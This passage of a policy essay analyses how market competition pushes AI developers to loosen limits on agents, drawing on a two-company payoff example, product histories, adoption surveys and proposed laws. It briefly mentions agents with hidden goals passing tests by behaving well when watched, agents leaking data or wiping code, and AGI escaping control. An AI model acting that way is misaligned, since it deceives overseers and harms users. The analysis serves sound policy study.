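An example with invented numbers shows when restraint breaks down in an ordinary market. Two companies compete for 100 customers, and each sells either a tool or an agent. A tool earns $10,000 in profit per customer per year. An agent sells for $4,000 more, but the company expects to pay $6,000 per customer in compensation for harm. Twenty customers refuse to use agents, while the other 80 prefer them. Companies that sell the same product split its customers equally. Annual profits, in thousands of dollars, are:

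| | B sells a tool | B sells an agent |
|---|---|---|
| **A sells a tool** | A 500, B 500 | A 200, B 640 |
| **A sells an agent** | A 640, B 200 | A 320, B 320 |

A company earns only $8,000 per customer from an agent, so a monopoly would keep selling the tool. But a company that switches to agents alone gets 80 customers instead of 50, and its profit rises to $640,000. The other company then earns $200,000 if it keeps selling the tool and $320,000 if it switches too. So both switch, and each earns 36% less than when they both sold tools.

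If *m* is the profit on a tool, *a* the agent's price advantage, *L* the expected liability per customer and *d* the share of customers who refuse agents, neither company gains by switching first as long as

(1 − *d*)(*m* + *a* − *L*) ≤ *m*/2

If only one number changes, restraint stops being stable when the price advantage rises above $2,250, the expected liability falls below $7,750, or the share of customers who refuse agents falls below 37.5%. If between 29% and 37.5% refuse, one company sells agents and the other keeps selling tools to the customers who distrust agents.

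Restraint is also harder to restore than to preserve. An expected liability of $7,750 would have kept both companies from switching to agents, but once both sell them, the expected liability must reach $9,000 to make one company switch back.

In this example, customers' distrust of agents keeps companies from dropping restrictions only because each company sells a single product. If a company can offer an agent alongside its tool, it keeps its share of the distrustful customers. Liability then has to exceed $9,000 per customer to stop companies from adding agents, however many customers refuse to use them. This is closer to the real market, where people can use ChatGPT as a chatbot without ever turning on its agent features.

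The two companies would both earn more if they agreed to sell only tools, although antitrust law may limit such agreements.

### From chat to agents

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it could only reply with text. On March 23, 2023, OpenAI began letting it browse the web, run code and use other companies' services. Users had been asking for this since the launch, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023). The company kept the browser from submitting forms and the code from reaching the internet. It acknowledged that blocking internet access made the code tool less useful but called this the right trade-off to start with.

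On October 22, 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer by looking at the screen, moving the cursor and typing. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* says that a vast amount of work happens on computers, and that it is probably better to introduce the ability while models are still fairly safe than to add it later to a model that poses catastrophic risks. This argument is reasonable if agents are coming anyway, but not if developers could hold them back. In the product announcement, Anthropic advised developers to begin with low-risk tasks.

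Google followed in December 2024 with Gemini 2.0 and a prototype agent for the web. Google's *The latest AI news we announced in December* describes models that act on a person's behalf under supervision. NDTV's *Google Puts AI Agents At The Center Of Gemini Update* presented the releases as part of Google's effort to retake the lead in AI after ChatGPT's success. In May 2025, Google (2025) announced that the prototype's abilities would become an "Agent Mode" and began offering them to developers.

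OpenAI released Operator, an agent with its own browser, on January 23, 2025. *Introducing Operator* (2025) says the agent turns AI from "a passive tool to an active participant", saving people time and helping businesses win customers. OpenAI released Codex, its coding agent, in April. On July 17, it merged Operator with its research tool because many requests to Operator needed more analysis than the agent could do. OpenAI acknowledged in *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) that the new product's overall risk was higher, even with additional safeguards. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes the product's new ability to run code with limited network access.

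| | ChatGPT plugins, March 2023 | Operator, January 2025 | ChatGPT agent, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Web forms** | Browser cannot submit them | Allowed | Allowed |
| **Running code** | No internet access | Not included | Limited internet access |
| **Purchases** | Only through other companies' plugins | User must approve | User must approve |
| **Bank transfers** | Browser cannot make them | Refused | Refused |

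OpenAI more readily removed limits on what its agent could access than limits on consequential actions. But in July 2025 it also said it would keep adjusting how much oversight users had to provide, to make the agent more useful while keeping it safe.

These announcements are mostly about customers and hardly mention competitors, so they don't prove that competition caused the changes. A monopoly would also sell agents if customers paid enough extra to cover the liability. The timing is more suggestive, since within about three months all three companies introduced agents that could use a browser or a whole computer. That could also be because the technology became good enough for all of them at about the same time.

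At the World Economic Forum in January 2025, Bengio said that companies were putting resources into agents because "that's where they can make the fast buck", and called the pressure to automate work and cut costs "irresistible". Goldman (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, reports what Bengio said about his talks with leaders of the major laboratories. He said that many of them share his concerns, but that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic believe they have to stay at the frontier to do any good. In the race model, that belief has the same effect as enmity, because a team that trusts only itself to build AI well will accept more risk to get there first. Bengio isn't a neutral observer, since he leads an organization that is developing an alternative to agents, but his description fits what the companies did.

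### How OpenAI's staff moved to agents

Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, compared use of ChatGPT and Codex by OpenAI's staff, by people at other organizations and by individual customers. They counted users over 28 days and measured output in tokens:

| | Share of active users who used Codex | Codex's share of output |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff | Almost all | 99.8% |
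| Other organizations | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| Individuals | Under 1% | 16.5% |

OpenAI's employees took up Codex in less than a year. Through August 2025, it produced less than 10% of the average employee's output, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026). By December, engineers were doing most of their AI-assisted work through Codex. The legal and recruiting teams still barely used it in January 2026, but their share reached about 20% by early April and about 75% within another month, while the company ran training sessions encouraging everyone to switch.

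By June 2026, the median employee had agents running for 2.5 hours a day. At the 99th percentile, the total was about 71 hours, which requires several agents working at once. Codex customers outside OpenAI were also delegating longer tasks. The share of individual users who gave Codex at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) notes that a model estimated these times from a small sample of users.

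These figures are good evidence that people who can use agents freely will choose them over a chatbot for most kinds of office work. They are weaker evidence of how much the agents accomplish, because tokens measure the amount of text, and an agent can write a lot of text during a single task. The two products also don't separate chatbot use from agent use precisely, since ChatGPT used tools in 21.9% of its turns and Codex in only 60.3%. OpenAI sells Codex, and everyone who wrote the paper works for the company or was paid by it.

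OpenAI's staff may be a poor guide to how everyone else will use agents, because they pay nothing for extra use, know the models unusually well and have colleagues who build them. A hospital or bank has other reasons to limit its use of them, including the harm a mistake could do, and those reasons may remain even after its employees get used to agents. *The Agentic Harness War*, a Business Engineer newsletter article that summarizes the paper, nevertheless treats the three groups as points on one timeline, with everyone else eventually using agents as OpenAI's staff do now.

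The newsletter also summarizes data from Anthropic, in which the same model worked more autonomously in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, than in chat. One blog-post task took 13 rounds in chat but one prompt in Claude Code. Releasing a new product was therefore enough to relax the restriction.

### Buyers who hold back

Most companies adopted agents much more slowly than OpenAI. Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026) surveyed 3,235 business and technology leaders in August and September 2025. Of these, 23% said their companies made at least moderate use of agents, and 74% expected to within two years. Only 21% said they had a mature system for governing agents. All the respondents were already involved in their companies' AI projects, so adoption across the economy was probably lower.

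Deloitte's *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026) surveyed 501 leaders at American companies that were at least piloting agents. Only 15% had large-scale systems of several agents working across departments, and 70% didn't feel they could trust and govern agents. Yet 61% expected most of their agents to be generally autonomous within four years, with people overseeing them. This looks more like a delay in adopting autonomous agents than a lasting preference for tools.

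Some buyers do insist on approval steps. A former vice president at a large telecommunications company told Deloitte that they had expected to automate jobs, but that employees would initially have more work, watching the agents and stepping in wherever a decision needed an accountable person. Supervision also reduces the price advantage of agents. Axios' *OpenAI's Operator agent clicks, types and buys for you* (2025) noted that having to watch Operator could use up some of the time it saved users. In Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026), a researcher describes having Codex update an old paper with new data. It did much of the work correctly but missed some data and miscoded some of the rest, and he concluded that it needed close supervision by someone at PhD level.

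Withdrawn products are weaker evidence of restraint. OpenAI closed Operator's website because it had moved the agent into ChatGPT, where more people could use it. Plugins, which it also withdrew, had not yet found a market by June 2023, according to remarks attributed to OpenAI's chief executive (Willison, 2023). Neither case shows a company giving up a profitable agent because it was unsafe.

Accidents could make caution profitable. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper, Jackson (2026) argues that companies and countries compete on the benefits of AI that remain after losses from accidents. He cites Deloitte's figures on adoption and governance, and reports of agents that leaked sensitive information or wiped out a company's code. Suppose one company gains $10 million a year from agents but loses $6 million a year to accidents, while a more careful one starts a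 year later, gains the same amount each year and loses only $2 million. They are level after two years, and the careful company is $4 million ahead after three.

This is a good argument for running agents carefully, but a weak one for giving them up entirely. It also holds only if the company pays for the damage its own accidents cause. Governments face a similar choice, and they could be tempted to accept more risk than their companies would in order to get the faster growth that RAND's simulations show in an economy with agents.

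### Pressure to restore missing knowledge

Competition probably puts much less pressure on developers to restore dangerous knowledge they have filtered out than to loosen limits on agency. Most customers would pay more for an agent that finishes their work, but hardly any would notice whether it knew how to modify a virus.

Suppose the two companies in the example both sell tools without detailed knowledge of virology, and that two of the 100 customers would switch to whichever company restored it. If only one company restored it, that company would gain one customer, worth $10,000 a year. It would therefore keep the filter if removing it added more than about $200 per customer to its expected liability. By comparison, the expected liability had to be $7,750 to keep both companies from selling agents. A company has even less reason to restore the missing material for everyone if it can offer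 it separately to approved researchers.

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT agent shows that a developer can face pressure to loosen limits on what a model can do while tightening limits on the dangerous information it provides. OpenAI gave the model more ways to act, but also added its strictest safeguards so far against help with biological weapons, although it had no definite evidence that the model could give a novice serious help. Those safeguards relied on refusals and monitoring rather than on leaving information out of the training data.

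Competition pushes developers more strongly to drop restrictions on knowledge that many customers use, such as machine learning or current events. OpenAI introduced browsing partly to provide facts that were too recent, personal or specific to be in the training data.

Customers notice when an agent stops asking for approval before it spends their money, but they can't easily tell what a developer left out of the training data. A company that quietly dropped a data filter to save money or improve a benchmark score might not lose any customers over it.

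## Laws, liability and agreements that could keep restrictions in force

Customers can't enforce restrictions they can't see, and many would prefer an agent. A law that binds every developer could keep restrictions in force, because companies wouldn't lose business to less careful rivals by obeying it. This would remove the pressure that leads teams to cut precautions in the race model. Governments could require approval for the riskiest systems, limit computing power, or make companies pay for more of the harm their agents cause.

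### Aguirre's three factors

The physicist Anthony Aguirre is a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that the worst risks come from systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. Regulators would count how many of these a system has, a method that the Future of Life Institute (2025) also proposes. The more it has, the more its developer must do:

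| Factors present to a high degree | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Nothing |
| One | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on the use |
| Two | Register with a national authority | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| All three | Get a safety and security plan approved | A safety case that guarantees a limit on the risk, and an off switch that nobody can remove |
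| Computing above a fixed cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

A safety case is a documented argument that the risk of major harm is below a set level. National authorities would approve it. A company could avoid the strictest requirements by building a system that lacks one factor, such as generality. AlphaFold, for example, works only on proteins.

Under Aguirre's definition, a system has strong autonomy if it can do long tasks without significant human oversight, or "can easily be made to". Because of that last clause, a company couldn't sell a capable general model as a harmless chatbot when any customer could make it autonomous by adding a scaffold. But the clause also covers some designs the rule should encourage. LawZero plans to turn Scientist AI into an agent, so a regulator could put the predictor in the same tier as an ordinary agent. LawZero would then have to rely on its safety case,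 and would gain nothing from having built the predictor without goals. Aguirre acknowledges that a very capable general system may be hard to build without making it easy to turn into an agent. He suggests myopic training, or oracles that avoid questions about what to do.

A developer could also comply with the wording and still build an agent. It could have an employee approve actions 500 at a time and call this significant oversight. Or it could describe a coding agent as narrow, although an agent that can write any program can do most things people do with computers.

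### Tegmark's safety standards

Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who worked on the narrow AI experiments with Michaud, wants governments to set legal safety standards for AI, as they do for biotechnology. Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024) reports his argument that such standards have not deprived anyone of vaccines, because companies innovate to meet them. He expects AI companies to do the same and sell useful tools, while uncontrollable systems would fail the standard.

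A law requiring AI companies to show that a system is safe before selling it would put the burden of proof on them, as drug regulation does for drug companies. If a company could show this for a protein predictor but not for a general agent, it could sell only the predictor, even if the law never mentioned agents.

The comparison with drugs is weaker when it comes to testing. A drug doesn't behave differently because it is in a clinical trial, but AI models increasingly recognize when they are being tested, so an agent with a hidden goal could pass by behaving well during the test. A regulator could instead require a mathematical guarantee of safety, but nobody can yet give one for a capable general agent, so the requirement would effectively ban such agents.

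### Liability

Aguirre also wants courts to hold developers of systems with all three factors strictly liable, which means that victims would not have to prove negligence. In the earlier example of two companies, an agent earned $14,000 per customer before liability, and each company expected to pay $6,000 of that for harm. Suppose the true harm is $15,000 per customer, but victims can prove negligence for only 40% of it. Under strict liability, the company would have to pay the full $15,000 and would lose $1,000 per customer.

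Companies could stay under the ordinary rules by showing a government agency or an approved auditor that their system is weak, narrow, passive or provably safe. Liability would also be *joint and several*, so a victim could recover the full amount from any company responsible. A developer couldn't escape liability by selling a bare model to another company that adds the scaffold. It might still try to make its system qualify as passive by adding approval clicks that nobody takes seriously, or put the agent in a subsidiary with few assets.

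Liability works best for frequent, moderate harm. Suppose an agent has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, but a company worth $100 billion can lose at most $100 billion, so its expected loss is $100 million, or 1% of the expected harm. Aguirre would therefore make executives personally liable for gross negligence, with criminal penalties in the worst cases, and let judges halt dangerous projects. He still considers liability the wrong mechanism for preventing large-scale risks in the long run, and sees it mainly as a measure governments can introduce quickly while they build a regulator.

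### Limits on computing power

Aguirre proposed capping computation at 10²⁷ arithmetic operations for training a model and 10²⁰ operations a second for running it. At the time, no existing model had used as much computation in training as the cap allowed. A cluster running at 10²⁰ operations a second would take about 116 days to reach the training cap.

The training total includes the computing used for any other model that produced training data, so a company could not evade the cap by training a small model to imitate a forbidden large one. Chips could enforce the limits by shutting down unless their licenses were regularly renewed. Regulators could check a chip's location by timing its replies, since a signal that makes the round trip in two milliseconds cannot have come from more than 300 kilometers away. National agencies would run the system at first, and an international body like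 the one that inspects nuclear sites would take over later.

Computing power is much easier to measure than autonomy, but it is a poor indicator of how autonomous a system is. The same chips can run a chatbot or agents, and a developer below the caps could build as many agents as it liked. Agents can also cooperate by exchanging short messages, so a company might divide a large project among several clusters that each stay under the limit on computing speed.

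The caps would also have to fall over time. Aguirre cites a finding that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If language models improved at that rate, after three years an unchanged cap would allow performance that once took about 16 times as much computing.

### What the law requires now

The European Union's AI Act regulates systems mainly by what people use them for. Its strictest rules for permitted systems apply to "high-risk" uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. *Article 14*, the Act's human oversight rule, requires that a person be able to understand the system's limits, watch for problems, override its output and stop it safely. Oversight must also be in proportion to the system's autonomy.

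These duties don't apply yet. The rules for listed uses were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but an amendment delaying them entered into force on July 27, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The new dates are December 2, 2027 for listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. Only one had come out by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month.

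Even when the duties apply, they will not generally require a person to approve each action. A recruitment agent that rejects 1,000 applicants overnight might comply if a trained supervisor can monitor it, stop it and reverse its decisions. The exception is systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. Two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border control.

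Adding a human reviewer would not take a company's system out of the high-risk category, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary of draft guidelines from May 2026. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would also count a general-purpose system as high-risk if its maker promotes it for high-risk uses and rules them out only in the terms of service. This closes a loophole, but it also puts a tool and an agent for the same job in the same category. The main legal advantage of choosing the tool is that it may need less elaborate oversight.

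California has gone further for decisions to discipline or fire workers. Hale (2026), in *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'*, reported on October 1 that Newsom had signed the act. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, explain that employers may not discipline or fire anyone based solely on an automated system, and that a person must corroborate the system's output if the employer relies primarily on it. An employer could still let an agent choose whom to fire and have a manager approve the list without reviewing the evidence, unless courts decide that corroboration requires such a review.

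U.S. Senator Mark Warner has proposed a registry of trusted AI agents and a duty for agents to act in their users' interests, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*. The proposal would restrict whose interests an agent serves without limiting how much it does on its own.

### Why companies can't simply agree

Without a law, developers could promise one another to keep restrictions in place. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down together and work more on safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued all four companies in federal court in California.

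The plaintiffs in an antitrust lawsuit against four AI developers argue that when rivals agree to progress more slowly than they would under competition, subscribers get less for their money (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). As evidence of earlier coordination, the plaintiffs cite a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026).

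In his essay, Amodei had already asked the government to mediate talks between the laboratories "or at least enable" them, and he sought a narrow antitrust waiver for discussions of safety. Altman thought safety work did not have to wait for a waiver.

The suit may fail, since four executives praising an idea in public is not clearly an agreement. But a real pact to sell only tools would be easier to challenge in court. In the two-company example, it would raise both companies' profits, while most customers would lose the product they prefer. A safety motive might not be a defense. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, and rejected its argument that the ban protected public safety. A law requiring companies to sell only tools would avoid this problem, because the companies would be obeying the law instead of making an agreement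 with each other.

### What AI leaders say they would accept

A dispute in November 2026 suggests which laws AI companies might support. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported a consensus among some Anthropic employees that people will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. She cited Amodei's remark in February that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", but also his view that people should stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, rejected a "handover" of society to AI, and Altman wanted people to have agency over the future. Neither named Anthropic. The company replied that Amodei has often argued for human control and that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

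Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will. He distinguished between AI governing society, which he opposes, and AI doing a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a drug (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He accused rivals of talking about human control without substantially changing what they build. Axios stood by its report.

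Public statements are easy to make, and Amodei's test applies to Anthropic as well. Judging by their products, all these companies accept agents that do long tasks alone, and none of the executives proposed giving them up. But Amodei said it may make sense to slow or stop some deployments, either to limit job losses or to keep AI from developing more powerful systems by itself, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article. Altman, Musk and Hassabis had also backed more caution about AI that improves AI. A law requiring human supervision of automated AI research would therefore fit these leaders' stated views much better than a law against agents in general.

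### The case against restriction

Restrictions would delay benefits, and RAND's simulations suggest that safety would have to be worth at least 1.2 times a year's GDP to make up for the lost output. Aguirre accepts that cures for diseases would take longer without AGI, but argues that people can wait and still get nearly all the benefits later, whereas a catastrophe is permanent. That is true of humanity as a whole, but about 60 million people die each year, and those who die of a disease that an agent would have helped cure would not live to benefit. Their number depends on how much slower medical research is with tools alone, which nobody has measured.

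Another objection is that countries without restrictions would pull ahead. Amodei has argued, for example, that democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deploy them first. In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark answers that building controllable AGI has proved harder than many researchers expected, so AGI would probably take control no matter who built it, which would make winning the race worthless. Aguirre adds that very few companies can make the necessary chips, so countries that sign an agreement could refuse to supply those that don't.

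If Tegmark is right about systems that nobody can control, his answer works for them, but not for an agent that repairs software reliably and stops when told. A country that bans such an agent gets less software repaired. Inspectors would also have trouble verifying a ban on such agents abroad, because counting a data center's chips doesn't show whether they are running agents.

Lawmakers would also have to define an agent, which is hard. If a person approves every tenth step, the system is part tool and part agent, and a legal threshold at ten steps would encourage companies to bundle more work into each step. The EU's rule on identifying people and California's rule on firing workers avoid the need for a definition by naming an action that requires a person's decision, whatever kind of system proposes it. Lawmakers could also require a person's decision for making large payments, deleting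 critical data or starting to train a more powerful model. Most of an agent's work could then proceed without approval, but the rules wouldn't cover dangerous actions that nobody had thought to list.
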